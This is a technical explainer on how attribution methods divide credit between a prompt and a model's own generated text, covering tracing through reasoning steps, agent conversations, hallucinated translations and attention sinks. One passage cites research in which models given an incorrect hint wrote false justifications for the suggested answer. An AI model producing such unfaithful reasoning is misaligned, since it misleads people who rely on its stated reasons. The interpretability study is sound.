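The prefix received more mass than the question, even though it never contained more than 15 tokens because the answers stopped at 16. Template tokens received the most, probably because attention heads often direct spare weight to such tokens. Most of the prompt's 71% therefore fell on text the user didn't write.

Nguyen then held the prefix fixed, recalculated the scores and compared the two rankings of the prompt tokens. The rank correlation was 0.63, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. The overlap between the two top-five lists was 0.56. If this is the fraction of tokens they shared, the lists had slightly fewer than three tokens in common on average. Someone who reads only the top few tokens would often get a different explanation of the same prediction.

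### How far the ranking result goes

In this comparison, Nguyen changed two parts of the attribution question at once, making the prefix ineligible and holding it fixed. The change in ranking must come from holding the prefix fixed, because making it ineligible would only hide its scores and leave the order of the prompt tokens unchanged. Nguyen attributes the 0.63 to eligibility in the discussion of the experiment but, more accurately, to conditioning (what the analysis holds fixed) in a table of results.

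The result also depends on the attribution method. Leave-one-out and gradient times input give prompt tokens the same scores whether the prefix is eligible or fixed, so either method would have produced a correlation of 1 on the same 120 questions. The 0.63 is specific to Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline on one model, and Shapley values or a surrogate could give a higher or lower correlation.

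Whether 0.63 is low depends on how much the rankings vary for other reasons. One useful control would be to repeat the calculation with a different number of points along the path, or with more precise arithmetic than Nguyen's 16-bit numbers. Another would be to hold fixed a random group of prompt tokens, equal in number to the prefix tokens, and measure how much the ranking of the remaining tokens changes. Nguyen reports no repeat-run control.

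Changing only the attributed quantity, the nearest comparison in the paper, gave rank correlations between 0.47 and 0.62. Holding the prefix fixed therefore reordered the prompt tokens about as much as changing the attributed quantity, or slightly less. This supports Nguyen's case that analysts need to report both choices, but the comparison is between two deliberate choices, so it doesn't measure numerical noise.

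The percentages are less reliable than the rankings. The router switches abruptly between experts, so the scores on this model can miss the total that completeness requires by a wide margin. The 29% is therefore a share of the scores the method produced, not of a known change in the logit. It shouldn't be read as the proportion of an answer that comes from the model's own words, especially since longer answers give the prefix more tokens that can receive attribution. Nguyen found that the rankings still passed deletion and insertion tests, which remove or add highly scored tokens and check the effect on the output.

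### The self-attribution fallacy in a hallucinated summary

The self-attribution fallacy is the mistake of reading a high prefix share as evidence that the prompt hardly mattered. Nguyen illustrates it with a summary that contains a hallucinated name, which doesn't appear in the source document. A developer runs Integrated Gradients on that name, with both the document and the unfinished summary eligible. The words just before the name receive most of the attribution, and the document receives little. The developer concludes that the model invented the name from its own earlier words and that the document had nothing to do with it.

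A made-up case shows why this conclusion doesn't follow. An article describes a new museum in Bilbao, and the summary calls it the Guggenheim, a name the article never uses. The model had just written "the new museum, the". These words make the name of some museum likely, while "Bilbao" in the article determines which one. Let s stand for "Bilbao" and g for the generated words, and let the logit of "Guggenheim" be

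f = 6g + 6sg

When both are eligible, Integrated Gradients gives 9 to the generated words and 3 to "Bilbao", a quarter of the total. Yet removing "Bilbao" would halve the logit, from 12 to 6. "Bilbao" scores low because the method divides the interaction equally and gives the generated words another 6 for their separate effect.

To fix this, Nguyen attributes the log-probability of the whole hallucinated name to the words of the source document. The summary up to the name stays fixed, and the log-probability is conditioned on both that text and the document. In the example, "Bilbao" now receives the full 6, so the developer learns that the article triggered the error and that the model filled in a famous name from its training.

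This remedy works best when the name first appears. If the summary mentions the Guggenheim again two sentences later, the first mention is part of the fixed prefix and may be enough to explain the second. The article's words could then score close to zero, even though one of them led to the error. To credit the article for the later mention, an analyst would have to trace the influence back through the generated text step by step.

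Prompt-only scores can make the prompt seem more influential than it was. Some word in the prompt always ranks highest, and a display that rescales the scores to total 100% assigns the full amount to the prompt, however small its effect. Suppose the document raises the log-probability of the name by only 0.1 in total. After rescaling, the top word might still show 60%, although the document made almost no difference. A report of prompt-only scores should therefore include the total before rescaling.

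### Reasons to score the generated text

Some errors come mainly from the generated prefix. A model may repeat a phrase because it has already written it twice, or build on a wrong number from an earlier line. If the prefix is not eligible, the attribution map can't show either cause. In *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025), Walker and Ewetz treat each step of generation as a separate classification whose input includes everything written so far. They first score the prompt and all earlier generated tokens at every step, so they can trace influence through a whole answer.

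Scoring both prompt tokens and generated tokens has the longest history in machine translation research. A translation system reads a source sentence and a target prefix, the part of the translation it has already written. These systems sometimes hallucinate, producing fluent sentences that have little to do with the source. Researchers suspected that the target prefix had too much influence when this happened, and to test this they needed a method that scored both the source and the prefix.

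Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020), in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, adapted relevance propagation to transformers. They used a version in which all scores are positive and divided them by their total, so that at every step t

source shareₜ + prefix shareₜ = 1

The source share is 1 at the first word because there is no prefix yet. Voita and colleagues trained a transformer on a million English–French sentence pairs and averaged the shares over 1,000 test pairs of equal length. The source share fell as the translation grew. They attribute this to the longer prefix, which leaves the model less uncertain about which source words to use but requires it to do more to keep the sentence fluent. The source share also dropped sharply at the token that ends the sentence.

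Voita and colleagues next replaced the prefix with the beginning of an unrelated sentence in the target language. The source share dropped at every position, even when the unrelated prefix was a single token. They took this as a sign that the model is prone to hallucination. They also found that models trained on more data relied more on the source.

Voita and colleagues' shares depend on how relevance propagation treats negative contributions. They counted only positive contributions because the heatmaps didn't look reasonable to them when negative ones had equal weight. This makes the two shares easy to compare, but it also removes any evidence against a predicted word, such as a source word that made it less likely.

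Because these results are averages over a dataset, they can't show where one translation went wrong. In *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation*, Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2022) therefore developed ALTI+, which scores every source and prefix token for a single prediction. A transformer layer builds its output by adding up one vector for each token it reads. ALTI+ measures how close each vector is to the output, turns the distances into shares and multiplies the shares through the layers. With ALTI+ too, the source share fell when the researchers induced hallucinations. However, the method leaves out the decoder's feed-forward blocks, which do a large part of a transformer's computation.

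Ferrando and colleagues also found a case in which source-only scores would mislead. Translation models often direct much of their attention to the source's final punctuation mark or end token, which carry little of its meaning. The ALTI+ analysis showed that this attention let information from the target prefix pass through. An analyst who ranked only source tokens by attention weight would conclude that the full stop was important, when the model was relying on its own earlier words.

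### Later results on hallucinated translations

*Reducing Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation with Feature Attribution* (2022) used these scores to train a classifier that predicts which tokens are hallucinated. It applied Integrated Gradients to the source and the target prefix at every step, with padding in place of both as the baseline. The classifier's inputs included the entropy of the source scores and of the prefix scores, where low entropy means that a few tokens hold most of the attribution. The researchers expected an adequate translation to have low source entropy, because each translated word should depend on a few matching source words. Entropy adds information that the source share lacks, since two predictions can both have a source share of 50% while one depends on a single source word and the other on the whole source sentence.

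*Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection* (2023) examined hallucinations that models produced after small changes to the source sentence. The source contributed slightly more to these hallucinations than to the original translations, by about 0.1, whereas Voita and colleagues had found lower source contributions with random prefixes. The paper suggests that real model outputs may differ from the artificial hallucinations in the earlier experiment.

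This explanation is plausible. A random prefix is unrelated to the source, so continuing it fluently requires little from the source. In a real hallucination, the model generated the prefix itself with the source in its context, and it may still draw on the source in a way that produces the wrong words. A source share measures how much the source contributed, not whether the contribution was correct. In the Guggenheim example, too, "Bilbao" contributes strongly to a name that the article doesn't support.

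*Fabricator or dynamic translator?* (2026) cites research by Guerreiro and colleagues in which large language models' hallucinations were mostly translations into the wrong language, extra text and failed attempts to translate. Findings about the source share in older systems may not apply to these other kinds of errors. The paper also reports that an earlier comparison of detection methods found the log-probability of the whole translation to be the best detector overall. Span-level attribution divides this log-probability among the prompt tokens, but the log-probability itself can be calculated without attribution. Source and prefix scores are therefore more useful for investigating a suspicious translation than for finding one.

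### How the balance shifts over a longer answer

Nguyen's answers were too short to show what happens once the generated text outgrows the prompt. In *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms*, Cho, Roh and Kim (2026) tracked the balance between prompt and generated tokens over about 30 tokens in Alibaba's Qwen3-4B. They sampled five continuations from each of 40 contexts based on AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous questions. They scored internal features at particular token positions. These features come from transcoders, which are separately trained networks that imitate parts of the model with simpler units. For each target, they recalculated the scores with the prompt and all earlier generated tokens as possible sources, then compared the total absolute scores at prompt positions and at generated positions.

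The prompt dominated at early and middle positions. The two shares were roughly equal around position 25, and by position 30 the generated text had about 55% of the mass and the prompt about 45%. This agrees with the direction of the translation results and fits Nguyen's measurement, where the whole prompt had 71% in answers of up to 16 tokens. The agreement is only rough, because the models, prompts, methods and features all differ, and Cho and colleagues kept at most 512 internal features in each recalculation.

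Part of the shift occurs because the number of generated tokens that can receive scores grows. At position 30, there are 29 of them. If the question has 12 tokens and every token received the same mass, the prompt's share would be 12/41, or 29%, and the generated text would have matched the prompt's total at position 13 instead of 25. At the measured share of 45%, prompt tokens would average about 3.8% of the mass each, twice the 1.9% for generated tokens, even though the generated text has the larger total.

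The prompt can keep contributing even as its share falls. When Cho and colleagues made only prompt features eligible in a separate calculation, the total absolute score was highest for the first one or two generated tokens and then declined gradually. At position 31, it was still more than half its peak. An analyst who saw only the shares could mistake growth in the prefix's contribution for a collapse in the prompt's.

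The prompt features that matter most change as the model generates its answer. Neighbouring generated tokens had similar sets of top features, but the similarity faded with distance. Beyond a gap of about 10 tokens, two positions in the same answer shared no more top features than positions in different answers to the same prompt. With another measure of distance, the limit was about 13 tokens. Prompt-conditioned scores for one word are therefore a poor guide to why the model wrote another word a sentence later.

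Cho and colleagues' main analysis is span-level and prompt-only, averaging each prompt feature's scores over the whole continuation. To check that this average still identifies features with a real effect, they changed the strength of the 10 highest-scoring features and, for comparison, of 10 random ones. Suppressing the highest-scoring features lowered the logits of the generated tokens by 0.093 on average, and amplifying them raised the logits by 0.232. Changing the random features had a less clear effect. Features selected using only the first token, the last token or the first five tokens shifted the logits in the same directions, but by less than those selected using the whole span.

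## Tracing influence through reasoning steps and earlier turns

A word in the prompt can affect an answer through text the model writes in between. In the museum example, prompt-only scores for a second mention of "Guggenheim" leave out this effect because they keep the first mention in place.

These routes matter most in models that write a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps that can run to thousands of tokens, before giving a short final answer. The last step often already states the result, so the model only has to copy it. If the reasoning stays fixed while the prompt varies, the answer hardly changes, and every word of the question may score close to zero.

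A score of this kind measures direct influence, the effect of a feature on the target with the text in between held fixed. Total influence also includes the feature's effect through that text. Several recent methods try to estimate total influence from direct influence by tracing scores backwards through a finished response, without generating new text.

### A two-step example

Suppose a model reads two prompt tokens, p1 and p2, and generates two tokens, y1 and y2. An attribution method gives these shares:

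| Target | From p1 | From p2 | From y1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| y1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | – |
| y2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

An analyst who wants prompt-only scores for y2 might drop the 0.7 and rescale the rest. That gives 0.1/0.3 = 0.33 for p1 and 0.2/0.3 = 0.67 for p2, so p2 looks twice as important as p1.

Tracing passes the 0.7 on to the tokens that y1 came from:

p1: 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.73

p2: 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.27

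The ranking is now reversed because p1 had most of its influence through y1. If a third generated token drew only on y2, its direct prompt scores would be zero and could not be rescaled, but its traced scores would still be 0.73 and 0.27.

### Attribution graphs and the sum over all paths

Walker and Ewetz carry out this calculation for whole responses in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*. Their method, CAGE, starts with any ordinary attribution method and builds a table of its scores for every generated token. The experiments apply the same steps to sentences instead of tokens to save computation.

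The raw scores in the table below produce the shares above. The table includes a third prompt token, p3, which made y1 less likely.

| Target | p1 | p2 | p3 | y1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y1 | 4.5 | 0.5 | −2.0 | – |
| y2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0 | 3.5 |

CAGE replaces negative scores with zero, then divides each row by its sum, which is 5 in both rows. This gives a matrix A of shares, in which p3 has no share. Each share is the weight of a graph edge from an earlier token to a later one.

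Multiplying A by itself gives the influence along paths with one token in between. A third factor gives the paths with two tokens in between, and so on. The total is

A + A² + A³ + … = A(I − A)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix. The series ends by itself, because influence only runs forward and a response has finitely many tokens. In the example, the row of A for y2 gives 0.1 and 0.2 to the two prompt tokens, the row of A² adds 0.63 and 0.07, and A³ is zero. CAGE reports only the prompt columns, which always sum to 1 for each generated token. The paper also prints a step-by-step sum that, taken literally, stops at paths with one token in between, so anyone who reimplements the method should use the closed form.

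Dividing by the row sums makes the calculation stable, but the scores no longer add up to a change in log-probability, and a token that barely depended on anything counts as much as one that depended heavily on its context. If the target is a span, CAGE adds up the rows of its tokens, so in the translation example "est" would have the same weight as "chien", although the prompt raised the log-probability of "chien" by 5.7 and that of "est" by only 1.6.

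Removing negative scores hides any evidence against a step. Walker and Ewetz accept this because negative values become unstable, change sign and cancel each other as they pass through the graph. They report that results were substantially worse when they relaxed either rule.

The calculation also assumes that influence is linear, meaning that y1 passes on the influence of its sources in the same proportions to every later target. This assumption can misplace credit even if every number in the table is correct. Suppose y1 is the sentence "Anna is 34 and lives in Leeds", and most of its attribution is on the prompt sentence that gives her age. A later sentence says that her train leaves from Leeds, which uses only the city from y1. CAGE has a single number for the link between the two sentences, so most of the credit passed back through y1 still goes to the prompt sentence about her age. Walker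 and Ewetz describe the method as an abstraction for tracing influence, not a direct interpretation of the model's internal computation.

### How well CAGE finds the relevant sentences

Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE with five attribution methods on two Llama 3 and two Qwen 3 models. One test used school maths problems with irrelevant sentences mixed in. A good explanation of the final answer should give each relevant sentence a fair share of the attribution. They counted a relevant sentence as covered if its share was between 0.5 and 1.5 times what it would get from an equal split among the relevant sentences.

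CAGE improved coverage in 17 of 20 comparisons, by 40% on average, but the gain varied widely between the five methods. Based on the published figures, the mean gain was about 87% for two of them. One blanks out sentences and measures the drop in log-probability, and the other, ReAGent, replaces sentences with plausible text from another model. The mean gain was about 9% for the other three methods. These are Integrated Gradients, a combination of Integrated Gradients with attention weights, and Context Length Probing, which also blanks out sentences but measures the change in the model's whole probability distribution.

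Coverage is also a lenient measure. With four relevant and four irrelevant sentences, the accepted range for a relevant sentence runs from 12.5% to 37.5%. A map that gives all eight sentences the same score puts 12.5% on each, so it achieves perfect coverage without distinguishing relevant sentences from irrelevant ones. Tracing combines many paths and may even out the scores, which alone could raise coverage.

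The deletion tests are better evidence, because they depend on how the scores rank the sentences. The researchers removed prompt sentences from the highest-scoring down and recorded how quickly the probability of the original output fell. In the main results, CAGE did better than direct scores in all 80 comparisons. The average improvement was 16% on the maths problems and 11% on two other datasets, one for fact retrieval and one for multi-step question answering.

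One of the paper's examples shows how easy it is to over-interpret a traced score. The model had to list three of five facts, and it chose the second, third and fifth. CAGE's explanation of the last two choices also gave credit to the second fact. Walker and Ewetz take this as a sign that the model tracks what it has already listed to avoid repetition. But the second fact would receive credit if the first listed sentence affected the later ones in any way, for example by setting their format.

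### When reasoning absorbs the attribution

Scoring every token separately becomes slow when the reasoning is long. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) propose a faster method, FlashTrace, in *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*. They motivate it with a task in which Qwen3-8B had to follow variable assignments scattered through a text. The model answered correctly both with and without written reasoning.

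As the reasoning grew longer, its share of the attribution mass rose from roughly 80% to over 90%. Pan and colleagues then ranked only the input tokens. The top 10% contained 26% of the relevant tokens when the model answered directly and under 10% when it reasoned first. A random ranking would capture 10% on average, so after reasoning the scores were no better than chance at finding the relevant input. This pilot used a single example, according to the appendix, so it illustrates the problem but can't show how large the drop usually is.

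FlashTrace saves time by treating a whole span as one target. In each attention head, a source token j contributes a vector vⱼ to every target token, multiplied by the attention weight between the two. The vector doesn't depend on the target, so the contributions to a span of m tokens add up to

Zⱼ = (α₁ⱼ + α₂ⱼ + … + αₘⱼ) × vⱼ

The expensive vector calculation is needed only once per source token, however long the span is. FlashTrace also adds up the target tokens' own vectors into a total Y, then measures how much smaller Y would be without the source's contribution:

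score = max(0, ‖Y‖ − ‖Y − Zⱼ‖)

Here ‖Y‖ is the sum of the absolute values of Y's coordinates. If Y is (3, 1) and Zⱼ is (2, 0), the score is 4 − 2 = 2. For a target of 5,000 tokens, the method took less than 20 seconds, while the fastest earlier method took more than 38 minutes.

Adding vectors before scoring can hide an effect. If a source contributes (2, 0) to one target token and (−2, 0) to another, its total contribution is zero and so is its score, although it affected both tokens. Pan and colleagues mention this possibility but did not see it harm their results.

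To get past the reasoning, FlashTrace works in hops. It first scores everything that precedes the answer. The reasoning tokens then become the new target, weighted by the scores they have just received. If w₀, w₁ and w₂ are the prompt scores from successive hops, and ρ₀ and ρ₁ are the shares that stayed on the reasoning, the final prompt scores are

w₀ + ρ₀ × w₁ + ρ₀ × ρ₁ × w₂ + …

When y2 is the answer and y1 is the reasoning, w₀ is (0.1, 0.2), ρ₀ is 0.7 and w₁ is (0.9, 0.1). The result is again 0.73 and 0.27.

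FlashTrace and CAGE differ for longer reasoning because FlashTrace normally stops after one recursive hop. Suppose the reasoning keeps 90% of the attribution in both the first pass and the hop. The prompt then receives 10% from the first pass and 9% from the hop. The remaining 81% never reaches the prompt, whereas CAGE would trace all of it back there.

### How much the recursive hops contribute

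FlashTrace recovered between 51% and 76% of the relevant tokens in the four variable-tracking tasks, while the best competing method in each task recovered between 17% and 25%. These tasks used texts of about 1,000 tokens, and the researchers kept only responses with a correct answer.

It is less clear whether the recursion caused the improvement. Pan and colleagues varied the number of hops on MorehopQA, a set of multi-step questions, and measured the average probability of the response as they deleted tokens. Lower values are better.

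| Method | Average probability during deletion |
|---|---|
| Information Flow Routes, the earlier method that FlashTrace extends | 0.146 |
| FlashTrace, no recursive hop | 0.127 |
| FlashTrace, one hop | 0.128 |
| FlashTrace, three hops | 0.133 |
| Token-by-token tracing, the slow alternative | 0.116 |

Pan and colleagues' method did just as well on one measure without the single hop, so their figures don't support their claim that it significantly improves faithfulness. A second measure, which also depends on whether the size of the scores matches the size of the effect, improved only from 0.209 to 0.205 with the hop. The advantage over the earlier method on this dataset therefore comes almost entirely from scoring the span as a whole. Recursion may contribute more to variable tracking, where the answer depends on an explicit chain, but they don't test this separately.

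### Images and many weak paths

Following only a few hops or the strongest paths can miss evidence that reaches the answer through many weak paths. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Evidence*, found this in models that answer questions about images. In one example, an officer's cap was important for the answer, and its influence passed through generated words such as "wearing" and "badge". The cap ranked 164th of 176 image patches by direct score, 51st when the researchers followed the strongest path, and 2nd when they added up all paths.

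Their method, VTRACE, uses nearly the same sum as CAGE but multiplies each step by a factor γ, so an analyst can give long paths less weight. Applied to the shares for y2, a γ of 0.5 halves the direct scores and quarters the part that passed through y1:

p1: 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.63 = 0.21

p2: 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.07 = 0.12

After rescaling, these are 0.64 and 0.36. The result approaches the direct scores of 0.33 and 0.67 as γ nears zero, and equals the traced scores of 0.73 and 0.27 when γ is 1. The ranking of the two prompt tokens therefore depends on γ, which the final map doesn't show.

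VTRACE also rebalances the image and text scores, because existing methods tend to rank answer options and punctuation above the relevant part of the picture. It masks the image, then the text, then both, and measures how much the log-probability of the response falls each time. If the drops are 4, 6 and 12, the Shapley value of the image is ½ × (4 + 12 − 6) = 5 and that of the text is 7. VTRACE then rescales the image scores to make up 5/12 of the total, without changing the order within the image or within the text. Yuan and colleagues report that, across six benchmarks, the average probability of the response during deletion was 18% lower with VTRACE, which indicates a better ranking.

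### Tracing through conversations and tools

An AI agent that books flights or handles refunds may look up records, summarise them for itself and act on the summary several turns later. *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) traces claims through such conversations.

 The nodes of their graph are whole turns: messages from the user, messages from the assistant and results returned by tools.

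In one Tokengeist example, an airline agent tells a customer, "your travel insurance will provide a full refund". An ordinary attribution method ranks the turn just before this claim highest, though that turn only confirms the cancellation and doesn't mention insurance. Tokengeist traces the claim to an earlier turn where the agent had worked out that the customer was eligible, then to the customer's health reason and a database record that showed the insurance, and finally to the user ID that the agent had needed to find the record.

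At each step, Tokengeist scores the sentences of all earlier turns and gives each turn the score of its best sentence. It follows up to three turns and treats them according to their type:

- at a user message or system prompt, the trace ends;
- at an assistant message, the method scores the earlier turns again, with this message as the new target;
- at a tool result, a fixed rule leads to the assistant message that called the tool, because the model didn't write the result and there are no attention weights to explain it.

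The trace stops after at most eight steps. Before evaluation, Tokengeist removes links whose scores are below 85% of the highest link score at the same turn.

After the first step, the target is a complete assistant message, even if only one phrase in it matters. This is the problem with Anna's age and city on a larger scale. Tracing a message that mentions a refund, a seat number and a new departure time leads back to the sources of all three.

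### What the rise in source recall measures

Tang and colleagues tested the method on 685 conversations between users and agents, measuring source recall, the share of original sources that a trace reaches. With average attention weights as the basic scores, recursion raised source recall from 11–38% to 82–94% across four models and two datasets.

Recall doesn't penalise a trace for including too much. On the dataset with longer conversations, traces contained on average about 18 of a conversation's roughly 27 turns before pruning removed weaker links. Recursion raised a stricter measure, which also penalises wrong links, from 16–21% to 50–55% on that dataset and from 36–40% to 66–73% on the other. That is a large improvement, but many links are still wrong or missing.

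"Wrong" here means different from a reference graph. Four GPT models independently annotated every claim, and a majority vote selected the reference. The researchers reviewed 100 graphs from the first model and settled the 1.1% of cases in which no two annotations agreed closely enough. They acknowledge that the results measure agreement with an annotation standard and don't reveal the model's internal causes.

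In a control experiment, Tang and colleagues replaced the attention weights with a simple measure of text similarity, which uses nothing from inside the model. Recursion still raised source recall from 40% to 77% on the longer conversations and from 59% to 81% on the shorter ones. High recall can therefore come from following similar wording through the transcript. However, the links were much less accurate with text similarity than with attention, so the model's internal signals do improve their accuracy.

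In the longer conversations, GPT-4.1 wrote the assistant's messages, while smaller open models supplied the attention weights. With this setup, an analyst can examine agents whose internals are inaccessible and find where a piece of information appears in the record, but can't determine what happened inside GPT-4.1.

When two of the open models traced text they had written themselves, direct attribution alone reached 27–70% of the sources, and recursion raised this to 89–98%. The large gap between direct and recursive attribution in the headline figures may therefore be partly due to one model reading text that another wrote. The results for self-written text cover fewer claims, because the researchers kept only those whose whole reference path survived when the model rewrote the conversation.

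### Where the trace stops

Every traced explanation depends on where the analyst stops tracing. *Shapley Flow* (Wang, Wiens and Lundberg, 2020) treats this choice in general terms and assigns credit to the edges of a causal graph instead of its nodes. The analyst draws a boundary between the sources and the output, and the edges that cross it share the full change in the output. Moving the boundary changes which edges receive credit but not the total.

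The shares from the two-step example can illustrate this:

| Boundary | Credit on the edges that cross it | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Just before y2 | p1 to y2: 0.1; p2 to y2: 0.2; y1 to y2: 0.7 | 1 |
| Just after the prompt | p1 to y2: 0.1; p2 to y2: 0.2; p1 to y1: 0.63; p2 to y1: 0.07 | 1 |

The generated token y1 receives most of the credit when the boundary is just before y2, and p1 receives most of it when the boundary is just after the prompt. These results are compatible. Nguyen uses the term "self-attribution fallacy" for the mistake of treating the first as evidence against the prompt's influence. The rescaled direct scores of 0.33 and 0.67 don't fit either boundary, because in each case they leave out an edge that crosses it.

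In the airline example, a developer who wants to fix the agent's reasoning needs the boundary just before the reply, so that the earlier decision about eligibility receives credit. A customer who disputes the refund probably needs the original facts. Tokengeist's rule for tool results doesn't quite provide these, because it continues the trace from the database record to the user ID, which only helped the agent find the record that showed the insurance. If the airline's database were wrong, a list of the trace's endpoints would contain the customer's message instead of the faulty entry. An analyst checking facts may therefore prefer to end the trace at tool results as well.

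*Shapley Flow* requires knowing how each intermediate node would change if its causes changed, which the table of shares doesn't show. For a language model, this means knowing what the model would have written in place of y1.

### Generating the text again

To measure total influence, an analyst changes the prompt and lets the model write new reasoning. The probability of an answer is the sum over all the reasoning texts r that the model might write:

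P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(r | prompt) × P(answer | prompt, r)

A change in the prompt can affect both factors. Direct influence includes only the effect on the second, and only for the text the model actually wrote.

Suppose a fact in the prompt raises the probability that the model takes a useful intermediate step from 20% to 90%. After this step, it answers correctly 95% of the time, and otherwise 10% of the time. The fact has no further effect once the step is there, so its direct influence is zero. Its total influence is large:

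with the fact: 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.865

without the fact: 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.27

The fact raises the probability of a correct answer by about 60 percentage points.

In practice, researchers can't list every possible reasoning text, so they draw samples. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan and colleagues, 2025), a well-known example, examines individual reasoning steps by generating new continuations and comparing where they lead. This takes a lot of computation, since 100 continuations for each of 40 steps means generating 4,000 texts.

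Resampling can understate the influence of a reasoning step. If an analyst removes a step and lets the model continue, the model may write the same step again in different words. The answer then stays the same, even though the information in the step was essential. The analyst has to check what replaced the step before concluding that the step didn't matter.

### Removing steps from a fixed text

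Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, distinguish such studies from what they call local causality, which concerns one particular text. Their method, AttriCoT, removes one unit at a time, such as a sentence of the question or a reasoning step, and leaves the rest of the text unchanged. It then measures the average log-probability of the tokens in each later unit. Measuring a removal's effect on all later units takes one run of the model, so a question with 5 sentences and a response with 40 steps need about 45 runs.

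AttriCoT then fits a linear surrogate for each later unit. The surrogate predicts the unit's log-probability from which earlier units are present. If the method removes only one unit at a time and adds no penalty for large weights, each weight equals the leave-one-out score. The surrogate becomes more useful when some runs remove two units together.

Unlike the shares in CAGE, these weights come from actual changes to the text and can be negative, so an analyst can see when a step made a later one less likely. Wei and colleagues report that on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, AttriCoT's scores matched the models' behaviour better than a masking method from *Thought Anchors*, by up to 15–30% depending on the model. The masking method also keeps the text fixed, so this comparison doesn't show that AttriCoT can replace resampling.

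### Why a traced path is not yet a cause

The weights from AttriCoT seem like something an analyst could multiply along paths, as CAGE does with its shares. In a linear causal model of ordinary quantities, this would give the exact total effect. If one extra degree of temperature adds two units of pressure, and each unit of pressure adds three units of flow, then one degree adds six units of flow. The multiplication works because pressure is both the result of the first equation and the input to the second.

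In a language model, the equation for y1 predicts its log-probability, but the equation for y2 takes as an input whether y1 is present. Lowering y1's log-probability makes the model more likely to write something else, rather than removing a fraction of y1 from the text. The effect on y2 depends on what the model writes instead, and neither set of scores contains that information.

A traced score can differ greatly from total influence. Let p1 be the instruction "Work in French" and p2 the problem "17 × 3". The model writes its working in French, y1, followed by the answer 51, y2. Removing the instruction makes every French word in the working much less likely, so p1 might well account for 0.9 of y1. If the working accounts for 0.7 of y2, the shares are the same as in the two-step example, and p1 gets a traced score of 0.73 for the answer. But without the instruction, the model would probably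 do the same calculation in English and still answer 51, in which case the instruction's total influence on the answer is zero.

A deletion test might not reveal the mistake. Pan and colleagues measure the probability of the original reasoning and answer together, and Yuan and colleagues likewise score the original response. Removing "Work in French" sharply lowers the probability of a response with French working, so the test would confirm the high score. The test is a valid measure of which prompt words made this exact text likely, but it doesn't measure what determined the answer.

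Pan and colleagues say that their scores measure how much of a token's representation reaches the target, not a direct causal effect. The written reasoning may also be a poor guide to the computation behind it. Wei and colleagues cite earlier research in which models given an incorrect hint wrote elaborate but false justifications for the answer it suggested. A trace based on similar wording would connect each step of such a justification to the one before and could miss the hint. A method with access to the model might detect the hint's direct effect if its basic scores are accurate.

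Traced scores are still useful for choosing what to examine. An analyst with a long document can use them to select the five passages most likely to have mattered, then remove each in turn and generate, say, 50 new responses each time. Removing a few low-scoring passages as well can show whether the trace missed something. This takes a few hundred responses, instead of the several thousand needed to test every passage, and it measures the effect on the answer directly.

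## Special tokens and chat-template tokens

In Nguyen's measurement, template tokens received 36% of the attribution. Much of that fell on the start token, which is the same in every conversation and unrelated to the question. Such a score may reflect the mechanics of attention, the choice of baseline or a real effect of the template on the answer.

### Attention sinks

An attention head gives each token it reads a weight α and adds up the tokens' value vectors v, which hold the information the head can pass on:

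output = α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + … + αₙvₙ, with α₁ + α₂ + … + αₙ = 1

Because its attention weights must sum to one, a head can't ignore all tokens. Many heads have a narrow task and have nothing to retrieve at most positions. During training, they learn to put their spare weight on a token whose value vector is close to zero, so they add almost nothing to the result. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys over 200 studies of attention sinks. Sinks usually form on the start token and on delimiters in chat models, on separator tokens in older models such as BERT, and on background patches in image models.

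*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) describes a head in the first layer of Google's Gemma 7B that puts most of its attention weight on the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the start token. In this head, the start token has the smallest value vector and the apostrophe has the largest, so the head outputs very little unless the previous token is an apostrophe.

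Attention sinks are stronger in larger models. Barbero and colleagues found that 46% of heads in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 put at least 80% of their attention on the start token on average, compared with 73% in the 70-billion version and 78% in the 405-billion version. In the largest model, the start token therefore receives at least 0.78 × 0.80, or 62%, of all attention, so it would dominate a map of the model's average attention weights.

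The sink can form on an ordinary token. *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (2026) reports that moving the start token to position 8 in Llama and Mistral models moved the sink there too. Qwen models don't add a start token automatically, and their sink forms on whichever token comes first. If that token is an ordinary word, excluding all special tokens still leaves the sink in the eligible set.

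### Attention weight, gradient and ablation

A sink can rank first by attention weight and last by contribution to a head's output. Suppose a head in the museum example attends to three tokens, and each value vector is a single number. The head's output is 0.80 × 0 + 0.15 × 2 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.35, where the first term is the sink's attention weight times its value.

| Token | Attention weight | Value | Gradient at the value | Gradient times value | Output minus output without the token |
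|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start token | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 | 0 | −1.40 |
| "Bilbao" | 0.15 | 2 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| "museum" | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

The start token has the highest weight and the highest gradient, but it contributes nothing to the output. Removing it still has the largest effect, because the head's remaining weights must sum to 1. The weights on the other two tokens rise to 0.75 and 0.25, and the output jumps to 1.75. If the analyst keeps the token and sets its value to zero, the output doesn't change. "Ablating the start token" can therefore mean two operations with very different results.

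*SinkRouter* (2026) finds the same gap between weight and contribution in real models, where heads dominated by the start token tend to add less to the residual stream, the running sum to which every layer adds its output.

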